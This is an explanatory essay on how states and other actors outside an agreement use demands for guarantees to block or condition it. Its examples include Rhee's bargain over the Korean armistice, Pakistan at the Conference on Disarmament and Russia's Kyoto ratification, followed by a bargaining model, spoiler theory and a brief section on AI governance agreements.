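# How Non-Signatories Use Demands for Guarantees to Block or Condition AI Agreements

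## What does it mean to put conditions on an agreement one has not signed?

South Korea did not sign the armistice that ended the fighting in the Korean War in July 1953. Its president, Syngman Rhee, had threatened to wreck the truce and had released thousands of prisoners of war during the talks. He let the armistice go ahead in return for, among other things, a mutual defence pact with the United States, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of *Confidential Memorandum, Before Agreeing to the Armistice Agreement* (1953).

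Like Rhee, other states, armed groups and companies can sometimes hold up a deal between others until somebody promises them something. They take on no duties under the agreement, yet they influence whether it is made and lasts. Most of the known cases come from peace settlements and arms control. The practice matters for artificial intelligence because governments and AI companies have begun to make agreements about how to build and use the technology, and some important actors have stayed out of them.

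### Signing, ratifying and being bound

Signing a treaty often does not bind a state to its terms. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that when a treaty is subject to ratification, a state that signs it only expresses its willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The state also takes on a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It consents to be bound later, by ratifying, which gives it time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Many routine bilateral treaties do not require ratification and bind on signature.

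The word "signatory" causes confusion. A commentary on Article 36 of the UN Watercourses Convention advises against using it for a state that has consented to be bound; once the treaty is in force for that state, the usual word is "party".

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. Its text normally sets the condition for this, which may be a date, a number of ratifications or the consent of a certain category of states. If the text sets no condition, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must consent first. A state that has signed a treaty can therefore still keep it from taking effect by not consenting to be bound.

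Rhee's position, which none of these mechanisms explains, shows that an agreement may in practice need consent that the law does not require. The United Nations Command, which led the war effort on South Korea's side, could conceivably have signed a military armistice without him. But Korean War Online observes that the truce would have been worth little if his government had fought on alone or created a string of incidents.

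### The terms of the bargain

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Outsider | A state, armed group or company whose consent an agreement lacks, including one that signs only after holding out |
| Patron | An actor, usually a state, that arms, funds or protects another and may bargain for it |
| Client | The actor that relies on a patron's arms, money or protection |
| Side guarantee | A promise to an outsider, outside the main text, so that it will join, acquiesce or stop obstructing |
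| Security guarantee | A commitment to defend the recipient, or to act on its behalf, if somebody attacks it |
| Security assurance | A weaker promise, such as not to attack or to consult, with no duty to defend |
| Side payment | Money, arms, trade access or another benefit in exchange for consent |

One promise can fit several of these terms. The Korean defence pact was a side guarantee because a patron gave it to its client outside the armistice text, and a security guarantee because it promised defence. In *The President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee) to the Assistant Secretary*, a letter of 9 July to the American envoy Walter Robertson, Rhee (1953) also recorded an understanding that no foreign troops would land in South Korea to guard prisoners. This was a side guarantee that did not promise defence.

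"Security guarantee" is the least clearly defined of these terms. Kates, Beta and Williams (2025), in *"Security Guarantees" for Ukraine*, find no universally accepted definition. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, grades such commitments from non-binding political statements to obligations backed by legal and military force. American usage is narrower. A speaker at Brookings (2014) said that to an American, a guarantee means a commitment of military force, and he gave the NATO allies, South Korea and Japan as examples of countries that have one.

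Ukraine sought security guarantees when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but had to accept assurances, which are weaker. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, part of that settlement, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* recounts that Washington and London offered only assurances because the word "guarantee" implied a commitment to use force. An assurance can still carry some obligation. Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War*, a 2015 commentary, argues that American officials drew the distinction to tell Kyiv that their response to a Russian violation would be limited, and that they never meant there would be no response.

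Even a guarantee leaves its giver some discretion. The American defence treaties with the Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan require action only "in accordance with constitutional processes", which lets Washington decide the nature and extent of its response, as the law firm White & Case (2026) points out. Rhee had wanted a stronger commitment, and in *Statement by President Syngman Rhee* (1953) he demanded American participation that would be "automatic and instantaneous".

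### Refusing, blocking, obstructing and bargaining

People speak of a state "blocking" an agreement when they may mean any of four different acts.

A state may simply refuse to sign an agreement. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 62 states, the African Union and the European Union did. The United Kingdom cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons, and the paper mentions no conditions that either government set for signing.

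A state can block an agreement from inside the negotiations only if it takes part in them and decisions need consensus. The intergovernmental group in Geneva that discusses lethal autonomous weapons works by consensus. In 2025, most of the states there wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The group could not outvote them, so it looked for extra wording to get around the dispute. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2025 it passed a resolution on the same weapons by 164 to 6, with Israel, Russia and the United States among the six opposed.

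An actor without a seat at the talks can still obstruct an agreement through its actions. Rhee did this when he released prisoners on 18 June 1953, since the armistice terms covered what would happen to them. An actor can also obstruct without requesting anything. For example, an armed group may shell a ceasefire line because it wants the war to continue, and no promise of protection would make it stop.

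An outsider using the full tactic obstructs an agreement, or credibly threatens to, and offers to stop if it receives a guarantee. Clark (1953), in *The Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, forwarded an unusually clear example, a draft note that Rhee had handed him on 22 June. Rhee wrote that his government "will have nothing to do with the armistice" and that no Korean would sign it. He then listed his conditions for leaving his forces under the UN Command. The United States had to conclude a defence pact before the signing and supply military and economic aid. The political conference after the truce had to last no more than 90 days, and foreign guards for the prisoners had to stay out of the country. He added that his units would carry out the troop movements the armistice required because they had to obey the UN Command's orders, not because Seoul had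 accepted the terms.

By 9 July the offer had become a promise to acquiesce in the armistice without signing it. "Although we cannot sign truce, we shall not obstruct it," Rhee told Robertson, so long as nothing done under the armistice harmed his country's survival.

In bargains like this one, it is hard to settle who delivers first. An outsider that stops obstructing before it has its promise gives up much of its leverage, while a patron that promises first cannot be sure the obstruction will end. Eisenhower (1953), in *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea*, offered on 6 June to negotiate a defence treaty promptly after the parties concluded and accepted an armistice, but Rhee wanted the pact beforehand. In a partial compromise, Rhee agreed that the Senate could ratify the treaty later, and Robertson warned him that ratification might depend on continued Korean cooperation with the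 armistice.

### Why an outsider asks for security

Many outsiders ask for money, but security is the more natural request when the agreement itself would leave the outsider more exposed. In *The President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee) to President Eisenhower*, a letter of 30 May 1953, Rhee compared an armistice that left Chinese troops in Korea to a "death sentence". He proposed that the Chinese and UN forces withdraw at the same time, on condition that a defence pact came first. He reasoned that North Korea had a military pact with China, and China had one with the Soviet Union, while South Korea had no pact to counter theirs. Money could not immediately replace the American troops if they left. Arms might partly replace them in time, and Rhee asked for those too, so that his country could defend itself without American soldiers having to fight there again.

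Relief from sanctions could have a similar effect even if no troops move. If an agreement lifts sanctions on a state and that state spends the recovered income on weapons, a neighbour outside the agreement faces a risk that the signatories may not share. A one-off payment does little to help that neighbour if the danger lasts for decades.

In the early 1990s, Ukraine wanted both money and security guarantees, and CISAC shows that each request addressed a different loss. Destroying missiles, silos and bombers would be expensive, so the United States agreed to pay for it. Russia supplied reactor fuel in exchange for the valuable uranium in the warheads. Ukraine asked for guarantees because it feared attack, but received less than it had sought.

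Timing adds to the pressure. Seoul believed its bargaining power would shrink once the war ended, according to Korean War Online. In a conversation published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Rhee also told American officials that a military agreement would be a convincing deterrent to the Communists only if the two governments concluded it before the fighting stopped.

### Sincere demands, bargaining moves and pretexts

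An outsider's demand for security may be sincere: it fears what the agreement will do to it and would stop obstructing if it got adequate protection. The demand may be a bargaining move, in which the outsider asks for more than it would settle for. Or it may be a pretext, in which the outsider expects others to refuse and plans to use their refusal to justify something it already means to do. The first two often occur together, since a frightened government also has reason to bargain.

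What leaders say in private is useful evidence. Robertson (1953), in *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, reported that Rhee spent nearly two hours repeating his objections to the armistice in front of his ministers. Alone with Robertson for about 50 minutes afterwards, Rhee was in a "strikingly different" mood and indicated that he would accept the truce with four changes, including an immediate guarantee of a defence pact. Some of the earlier performance was presumably for the ministers. But his distrust of American promises predated the negotiation. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he privately reminded the American ambassador that, in his view, Washington had gone against its 1882 treaty with Korea in 1904 and bore responsibility for Japan's domination of the country. The remark also served his case in the negotiation, but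 he did not invent the grievance for that purpose.

The demands a non-signatory keeps making can also suggest what it believes it needs. In a letter to Robertson dated 1 July, filed under the same title as the 9 July letter, Rhee (1953) made his cooperation depend on an American pledge to resume fighting until Korea was unified if the political conference failed. By 9 July he had promised not to obstruct and was asking instead for assurances of "moral and material support" for an effort by his own army. He kept asking for the defence pact throughout, so it seems he believed he needed the pact but could give up the pledge to fight.

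Whether the demand fits the danger also matters. A pledge to resume the war would have served unification more than protection, and Rhee still wanted unification after he had his treaty. According to the archive's summary of his *Memorandum, President Syngman Rhee to All Diplomatic Officials* (1953), dated 14 August, Rhee expected the armistice to fail and wanted to renew the war. In the Istanbul talks of March 2022, as Kates and colleagues relate, Russia insisted on being one of Ukraine's guarantors, with a veto over any help if Ukraine were attacked again. A guarantee that the most likely attacker can veto gives no protection against that attacker, so the demand made sense only as a way to keep others out.

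Evidence of a pretext is harder to find. On the eve of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Responsible Statecraft notes, Russia published two draft treaties demanding legally binding commitments from the United States and NATO. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a pretext, because a government may have a real grievance and prepare for war over it. Records showing that Moscow had decided to invade regardless of the answer would be far stronger evidence, as would its rejection of an offer that met its stated demands. Repeated demands are weaker evidence, because a government may be asking for something it was promised but has not fully received. According to Yungblud, around the time of the 1954 Geneva Conference Rhee pressed for the defence treaty to come into force and for the aid programmes to begin in earnest, both of which Washington had already promised him.

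### Agreements about AI

AI agreements take several forms. Political declarations, like the one in Paris, state shared aims. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose the title "declaration" because they do not intend to create binding obligations. Treaties bind their parties. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could lead to one, but at the end of 2025 states still disagreed about whether to negotiate a new instrument. In bilateral channels, two governments agree to talk or to warn each other of incidents. Companies make their own pledges or sign up to voluntary codes, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office drafted that code, and Meta refused to endorse it.

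There is no documented case of a state, armed group or company outside an AI agreement holding it up and offering to stop in exchange for a guarantee of its own security. Bruun and colleagues, whose survey covers 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, describe refusals to sign and disputes under a consensus rule but report no such offer. One likely reason is that a non-binding declaration poses little danger to a state that stays out, so the state has little need for a guarantee. Secrecy could also explain the lack of documented cases. The papers that show Rhee's bargain so plainly were marked "confidential" to "top secret" when officials sent them in 1953, and a similar exchange about AI today might not be public either.

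## Where does an outsider's power to block an agreement come from?

An outsider can bargain over an agreement only if the signatories would lose something by ignoring the outsider. A legal rule may require the outsider's consent. The outsider may control something the agreement depends on, such as weapons or territory, or be able to damage the agreement after it is signed. It may also have influence over one of the signatories. South Korean President Syngman Rhee's leverage over the Korean armistice came mostly from the prisoners of war and his army.

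### A rule that requires consent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives each of 44 named states a veto over its entry into force. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states, which are listed in its Annex 2, have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). The Arms Control Association calls these states "nuclear-capable".

At the start of September 2026, the nuclear test ban treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in summer 2026 brought the total to 179, but the treaty is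 still not in force.

Nine states share this veto, which gives each of them less leverage. If Egypt ratified, the treaty would still lack eight ratifications, so other states have little reason to offer Egypt concessions for its consent alone. A state may also refuse for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The US Senate declined to approve the treaty in October 1999. President Obama said in 2009 that he would seek its approval "immediately and aggressively", but he ultimately did not. A promise from abroad may do little to overcome a domestic obstacle like this.

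States have also had much of the treaty's benefit even though it has not entered into force. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. While that restraint lasts, the missing ratifications matter less to the treaty's supporters than they would if testing seemed likely to return. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

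A consensus rule works earlier in the process, because it lets a state stop a negotiation before there is any text to ratify. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva with 65 member states, has such a rule. On 29 May 2009, its members adopted a programme of work for the first time since 1998 (Acheson, *The Conference on Disarmament in 2009*, 2009). It included negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Members had settled the terms for those talks in 1995. The terms called for a non-discriminatory and verifiable ban on production (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2012).

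Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the Conference in August that his country had joined the May consensus despite "substantive difficulties with the text", according to a meeting summary from UN Geneva (2009). After May, the members still had to agree on who would chair the working groups and when they would meet, and they failed to do so, mainly because of Pakistan's reservations. Japan observed, in another record from UN Geneva (2009), that the Conference was unable to carry out its own consensus decision. The programme lapsed at the end of the year.

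In January 2010 Pakistan's National Command Authority, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, tied its position on the treaty to national security and "strategic stability in South Asia", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks* (2010). Pakistan blocked the Conference's agenda that month. IDSA's *Pakistan Will Oppose the Fissile Materials Cut-Off Treaty*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute, reports that Akram wanted to add two issues aimed at India, one of them conventional arms control. He objected to a treaty that would stop only future production. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Enhancing collective security through action*, he asked the Conference to clarify, before negotiations began, what would happen to existing stocks, or else to start with another of its core issues.

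A UN official, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, answered that nobody had yet discussed even the first article of a treaty. He found it hard to see how adopting a programme of work could harm any country's security (UN Geneva, 2010). His argument was reasonable, since Pakistan would have kept its veto throughout the talks. But blocking a finished treaty that the other members supported would probably have hurt Pakistan more diplomatically than blocking an agenda.

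Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again* reported that by March 2012 Pakistan had for several years been the only country preventing these talks from starting. Akram denied that Pakistan had caused the deadlock. The newspaper Dawn quotes him as saying that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament either. Both statements can be true, because different states may be blocking different items.

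Little has changed since. Explaining its vote at the United Nations in 2025, Pakistan called a treaty that excludes existing stocks a "non-starter". A Conference text in a 2026 collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies refers to a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations on any agenda item. Pakistan holds the last presidency of the 2026 session (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Pakistan, *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* includes the fissile-material treaty among the old issues still under discussion.

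Rhee asked for protection, but Pakistan has mainly asked for a different treaty. Its veto has delayed a treaty, which may suit it well enough, because without one it remains free to produce more material. Other governments could negotiate somewhere else, but their treaty would not bind Pakistan unless it joined.

### Control, damage and influence

No plan to remove the nuclear weapons from Ukraine in the early 1990s could work without the Ukrainian government, because the weapons were on its territory. But an outsider loses this kind of control when it hands over what it holds. Once the last warheads had left, Ukraine could no longer withhold them if the other side broke its word. Rhee's control over the prisoners was similarly limited, since he could release each of them only once.

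An outsider can damage an agreement without meaning to. Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes how, when some countries cut their production of a harmful substance, output may move to countries outside the agreement, which economists call leakage. The outsider earns more, and the signatories' cuts achieve less. This gives the outsider leverage only if it offers to stop in exchange for something.

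The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, addressed leakage with the threat of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. It later added payments to cover developing countries' costs. Outsiders often have reason to doubt such threats, because trade restrictions also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett argues that leakage made this threat believable, because signatories would otherwise lose production to outsiders. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that the hint worked.

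He doubts that the same method would work for climate change, because making almost any product causes some emissions, and the amount is hard to calculate for each traded good. In a later paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

Influence over a signatory is harder to document, because private conversations between leaders may leave no record. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007), a study of the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, cites a Greenpeace campaigner who thought it significant that Vladimir Putin began to back away from ratification after meeting George W. Bush in 2003. Bush had by then rejected the protocol. The timing is consistent with Bush having influenced Putin, but it doesn't show that Bush asked him for anything.

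Environmental groups, also outsiders, used the same route to advance the treaty. WWF's Russian office asked its European colleagues to get Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder to press Putin. Aleksei Kokorin, who ran the campaign in Russia, said it could never have succeeded without WWF's international network, though he had an interest in saying so.

A state can also influence another's decision without asking for anything. In 2023, for example, Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association.

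### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

Russia signed the Kyoto Protocol in March 1999 and took more than five years to ratify it. Until it ratified, Russia was a signatory but not a party.

UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) explains that the protocol needed ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention to enter into force, and that the developed countries among them had to account for more than 55 per cent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the emissions threshold became the obstacle. Russia accounted for 17.4 per cent of the 1990 total, and Henry and Sundstrom point out that no other remaining state had enough emissions to bring the protocol into force.

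Because the base year was 1990, before the collapse of Soviet-era industry, Russia could meet its target without making any cuts. Its emissions fell by an estimated 30 per cent between 1990 and 2000. The other parties therefore needed its ratification far more than any reductions from it, and its power came almost entirely from how the negotiators had written the rule.

The American withdrawal also made the treaty less profitable for Russia. Countries could sell spare emission allowances, and 2001 estimates of Russia's potential earnings ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. A 2004 estimate that excluded American buyers put the figure between $150 million and $2 billion. Russia therefore had more bargaining power and less to gain from the protocol itself, which gave it good reason to seek a reward elsewhere.

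Putin announced in April 2002 that Russia would soon move forward on ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, and his prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, repeated the promise in Johannesburg that September, but Russia then stalled. At a climate conference in 2003, Putin joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats. Henry and Sundstrom think he kept other governments guessing on purpose to see what they would offer. Some of his advisers also opposed the treaty. His chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, claimed that staying within its emissions limit would hold Russia's growth to 1.25 per cent a year, although most economists disagreed.

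At a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004, the European Union agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Putin said he would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. According to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004), the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. Russia instead promised a smaller increase in the price of gas for industrial users, from $27–28 per 1,000 cubic metres to $49–57 by 2010. Western Europeans were paying $110 for Russian gas at the time.

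Putin denied any formal link between the EU's support for Russia's WTO bid and Russia's ratification of Kyoto, Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* reported, but he came close to describing one in the same remarks. "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO," he said, and this "cannot but affect positively" Russia's position on Kyoto. His envoy to the EU had been blunter that month, saying that Russia wanted its interests satisfied in other areas and naming the WTO as an example.

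The most specific evidence comes from Alexander Golub of Environmental Defense, an American environmental group. He told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between and had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave up its demand on gas prices. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) reports a claim by Boris Makarenko, a Russian analyst, that the two sides had agreed on exactly this exchange in advance. Golub's account is more useful than Makarenko's because he was describing his own group's part, but it shows only that somebody proposed the trade.

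Other facts make a simple exchange of WTO terms for ratification less likely. The WTO talks had gone on for six years and involved real disputes over trade, and the EU got part of what it wanted on energy prices. People & Planet reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, presented the energy terms as "mutually supportive" of Kyoto's goals because higher prices would encourage Russians to use less energy. Putin gave no date for ratification. Vadim Novikov, an economist in Moscow, told VOA he was surprised that Russia had not had to ratify immediately.

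The EU also made its concession first and then had to wait. The Russian government did not decide to send the treaty to parliament until 30 September, but the lower house approved ratification on 22 October by 334 votes to 73. Most analysts, according to RFE/RL, attributed the speed to the Kremlin's wish to join the WTO soon. Russia still needed agreements with other members, including the United States, so it may have ratified as much to keep European goodwill as to reciprocate for a concession it had already received. The treaty entered into force in February 2005.

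This suggests an informal exchange. Henry and Sundstrom call the WTO concession a side payment that tipped the decision toward ratification, though they also give some weight to Putin's wish to look like a good partner to Europe. Some observers believed that he had favoured ratification all along. If they were right, the concession may mainly have sped it up. Either way, Russia obtained a trade benefit but no security guarantee, so the case shows how a legal veto can produce a reward but offers little evidence about whether it can produce such a guarantee.

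### How much can an outsider get?

A simple model helps to show what limits the price. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the outsider obstructs if the signatories ignore it | 0.6 |
| D | Loss to the signatories if it does | 80 |
| k | Cost to the signatories of bypassing or restraining it | 30 |
| B | Value of the guarantee to the outsider if the giver honours it | 50 |
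| q | Chance that the giver honours it | to be found |
| N | What the outsider gains by obstructing | 20 |

Signatories who ignore the outsider can expect to lose p × D, which is 0.6 × 80 = 48. But they can bypass or restrain it for 30 (k), so they will concede at most 30, the smaller of the two amounts, or min(pD, k).

The outsider accepts the guarantee if qB is at least N, where q is the probability it assigns to the signatories keeping the guarantee, B is what it gains if they do, and N is what it gains by obstructing. If B is 50 and N is 20, q must be at least 0.4. A bargain is then possible if the signatories lose no more than 30 by giving the guarantee and the outsider believes there is at least a 40 per cent chance that they will keep it.

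The guarantee can be worth 50 to the outsider even though the giver loses less than 30 by providing it. A defence pact that deters an attack, for example, protects the recipient without the giver having to fight. The difference between the outsider's gain and the giver's loss leaves room for a deal that both sides prefer to a confrontation.

Suppose the outsider is more distrustful and puts q at 0.3. The guarantee is then worth only 15 to it, and it refuses. The signatories could offer a bigger promise, but B would have to rise to about 67. They could also make the existing promise more believable, perhaps by stationing troops or ratifying a treaty early, but such steps cost money and might push the price above 30. Rhee's insistence on a pact before the armistice was, in these terms, an attempt to raise q. (Whether a guarantee is believed depends on much else besides timing, as the later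 histories of South Korea and South Vietnam show.)

Threats help the outsider only up to a point. If the signatories put the probability p that it will obstruct at 0.2, their expected loss is 16, and they will give up no more than that to prevent it. The most they will give up rises with p until p reaches 0.375, where the expected loss equals the 30 they would lose by bypassing the outsider. Beyond that, appearing more likely to obstruct gains the outsider nothing, and it would do better to make itself harder to bypass.

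A legal veto does this. Russia could hold up Kyoto for as long as it wished by doing nothing, so p was close to 1. After 2001 no other country's ratification could replace Russia's, and the EU could have bypassed Russia only by persuading the United States to return or by negotiating new terms with everyone else. Both would have been very difficult, so the most the EU would concede depended mostly on how much it wanted the protocol. Treaty drafters can write entry-into-force clauses that keep k low, but Kyoto's negotiators did not foresee that one country would hold the deciding share.

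### When several outsiders hold out

Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the signatories and three outsiders can each veto it. If only one outsider demanded 40, the signatories would still keep 60. If all three demand 40, the total is 120, more than the deal is worth, so there is no deal and the outsiders get nothing. If each demanded 30 instead, the signatories would keep 10 and everyone would gain.

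This is the hold-out problem. Each outsider may see that the total is too high and still prefer that the other two lower their demands. Each also has a reason to settle last. If the first two have accepted 20 each, the third can ask for nearly 60, and the signatories would still gain slightly by agreeing. Signatories can make every payment depend on all three consenting, so that they do not pay two outsiders only to have the third block the deal. But they still have to get the three to agree on how to share the money.

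The test-ban treaty has this problem with nine states instead of three. After the United States withdrew from Kyoto in 2001, Russia could demand more for its consent, but it was the only government the EU had to satisfy.

Negotiators can also change who takes part and what they discuss. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how adding or removing issues and parties affects a bargain. Its central concept is the zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that every side prefers to no deal. Adding an issue may create or widen this zone, or it may shrink or eliminate it.

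Bringing the WTO into the climate talks probably widened the zone of possible agreement. Russia cared a great deal about joining the WTO and the EU about Kyoto, so each could give up something it valued less. Pakistan's attempt to bring regional arms control into the Conference on Disarmament did not widen the zone. India replied that regional and bilateral issues did not belong there, and a concession to Pakistan on that subject would have been a loss for India. Adding an issue helps only if someone can concede on it without losing much, and in a body that works by consensus, every member the issue affects must be able to do so.

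Additional parties can help an agreement as well as hinder it. In one of his examples, a businessman wants to sell a firm whose future value is uncertain. The lowest sure price he would accept is μ − (γₛ/2)σ², where μ is the firm's expected value, σ² measures the uncertainty and γₛ measures how much he dislikes risk. A buyer who dislikes risk more (γ_b > γₛ) would offer less than that, so there is no sale. If the buyer brings in identical partners, so that n of them split the proceeds evenly, their joint offer rises to μ − (γ_b/2n)σ², which exceeds the seller's minimum when n is greater than γ_b/γₛ. If the buyer dislikes risk twice as much as the seller, a group of two would only match the minimum and a group of three would beat it.

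Several governments might share the risk of a security guarantee in the same way, if none of them would take it on alone. But unlike partners in a firm, who split a loss according to their shares, each guarantor may hope that the others will do the fighting. The outsider may then trust their joint promise less than one from a single strong ally.

Barrett explains why paying for consent may not be enough. No court or police force can make states obey a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members find it in their interest to keep it and to punish those who don't. He calls such treaties self-enforcing. In his analysis, side payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation such a treaty can sustain, because the promise to pay needs enforcing too. The Montreal Protocol's payments brought in poorer countries, but its members then had to make sure that rich countries paid, which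 is the problem of q in the model.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when more states are involved. In theory, two states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation if each is patient and punishes the other for cheating. This may not be possible with three or more states that are free to renegotiate. Punishing a cheat usually hurts the punishers too, and after the offence all the states may prefer to forgive it and carry on. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties and found in both that they achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share a resource.

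His reluctant states are free riders, which want the agreement to succeed without them so that they can enjoy the benefits while others bear the burden. Rhee, by contrast, expected the armistice to harm his country. Trade restrictions may work on free riders by removing the advantage of staying out, but a government that believes an agreement threatens its survival may accept a great deal of economic pain before it gives in.

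### What the model leaves out

The model treats p, N and q as known to everyone. In practice, the outsider knows best how far it is willing to go and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Putin's contradictory statements about Kyoto made it hard for European leaders to tell whether he would refuse without a concession. The signatories, in turn, know better than the outsider whether they intend to keep their promise. A bargain that both sides would accept can therefore fail because neither believes the other, and signatories may also make concessions to an outsider that was bluffing.

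Reputation affects both sides. Signatories who give one outsider what it asks for may encourage others to make demands, and that risk would justify refusing a demand that looks reasonable on its own. Signatories also have a reason to keep their promises, since a state known for breaking them will find it harder to make agreements later. If an outsider threatens to obstruct and then does nothing, fewer people will take its next threat seriously.

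The model also leaves out repeated demands. Suppose an outsider asks for 15, receives it, and then successfully makes the same demand twice more. Each demand is well below the ceiling of 30, but the total is 45, and the signatories would have done better to use a bypass at the start. An outsider could make further demands even after ratifying. The test-ban treaty, if it enters into force, will let a party withdraw on six months' notice when it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, so a state that had won something for its ratification could later threaten to leave.

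## What do theories of spoilers predict?

An outsider that receives a guarantee may stop obstructing an agreement, or it may ask for more. The bargaining model above cannot predict which, because it takes the outsider's aims as given. Scholars of civil war have studied this problem since the 1990s in the leaders and armed groups that attack peace agreements, whom they call spoilers.

Stedman first published his theory of spoilers in 1997 and restated it in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000). Much of the later work responds to it. He defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. In his view, peace processes create spoilers because the leaders in a civil war rarely all want peace at the same time or on the same terms.

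### What spoilers want

Some spoilers have signed the agreement they are undermining. The Khmer Rouge, a Cambodian communist movement, signed the Paris accords of 1991 and then refused to demobilise its soldiers. Inside spoilers like this tend to hide what they are doing, because they want the process to continue as long as it strengthens them. They comply enough to look sincere but try to keep their military strength. Outside spoilers have stayed out of the process or been excluded from it. They are more likely to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates or carrying out massacres whenever talks make progress.

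Stedman also sorts spoilers by their aims, and most of his advice depends on which type a spoiler is. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change that goal, so it signs an agreement only to gain an advantage. A greedy spoiler falls between the two, and its goals grow or shrink depending on the losses and risks it expects from pursuing them.

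These distinctions matter for guarantees because some earlier scholars thought that fear explained nearly all resistance to peace. They argued that a group keeps fighting because it fears its enemy might destroy it once it disarms, so an international guarantee can solve the problem by removing that fear. According to E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, Stedman drew on his time as an observer in Angola in 1992 to argue that these scholars wrongly assumed all negotiators were acting in good faith. He also rejects the opposite view, that every party to a civil war wants total power. If either view were right, signatories would not need to ask what a particular outsider wanted.

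A party's aims cannot be judged by how hard it fights, because a party with limited goals may treat them as non-negotiable and accept heavy losses for them. A party may become willing to compromise once an uncompromising leader has gone, but sometimes the followers are the obstacle. President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda was reluctant to carry out the Arusha Accords, the 1993 agreement meant to end his country's civil war, partly because he feared that his own supporters would attack him. A foreign promise to protect him from his enemies would not have removed that danger.

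Rhee's case shows how hard it is to identify an actor's type during a negotiation. He dropped his demand for a pledge to resume the war but kept asking for the pact. He may have had a limited aim all along and asked for extra at the start, or he may have been greedy and lowered his goals when Washington refused. The pact was a sensible offer in both cases, but if he was greedy, the United States also needed to stop him from raising his goals again. Stedman thinks a greedy spoiler can be part of a settlement only if others meet its limited goals and prevent it from adding new ones.

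### Inducement, socialisation and coercion

International actors that oversee a peace agreement, whom Stedman calls custodians, can respond to a spoiler in three ways.

Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants, for example through a side guarantee. Spoilers usually justify their demands by appealing to fear, fairness or justice. Groups that say they are afraid ask for protection, those that say the terms are unfair ask for a larger share of the benefits, and those that claim an injustice ask for recognition. A security guarantee therefore addresses only the demand for protection, and custodians still have to decide whether the fear is real. In Stedman's view, custodians often offer inducements by default, without considering whether they are likely to satisfy the spoiler.

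Socialisation means getting the spoiler to accept rules of behaviour, such as respect for human rights and election results. Custodians reward compliance, punish violations and keep trying to persuade leaders and the public that the rules are worth following. This takes time, and it assumes the spoiler cares enough about the rewards to stay involved.

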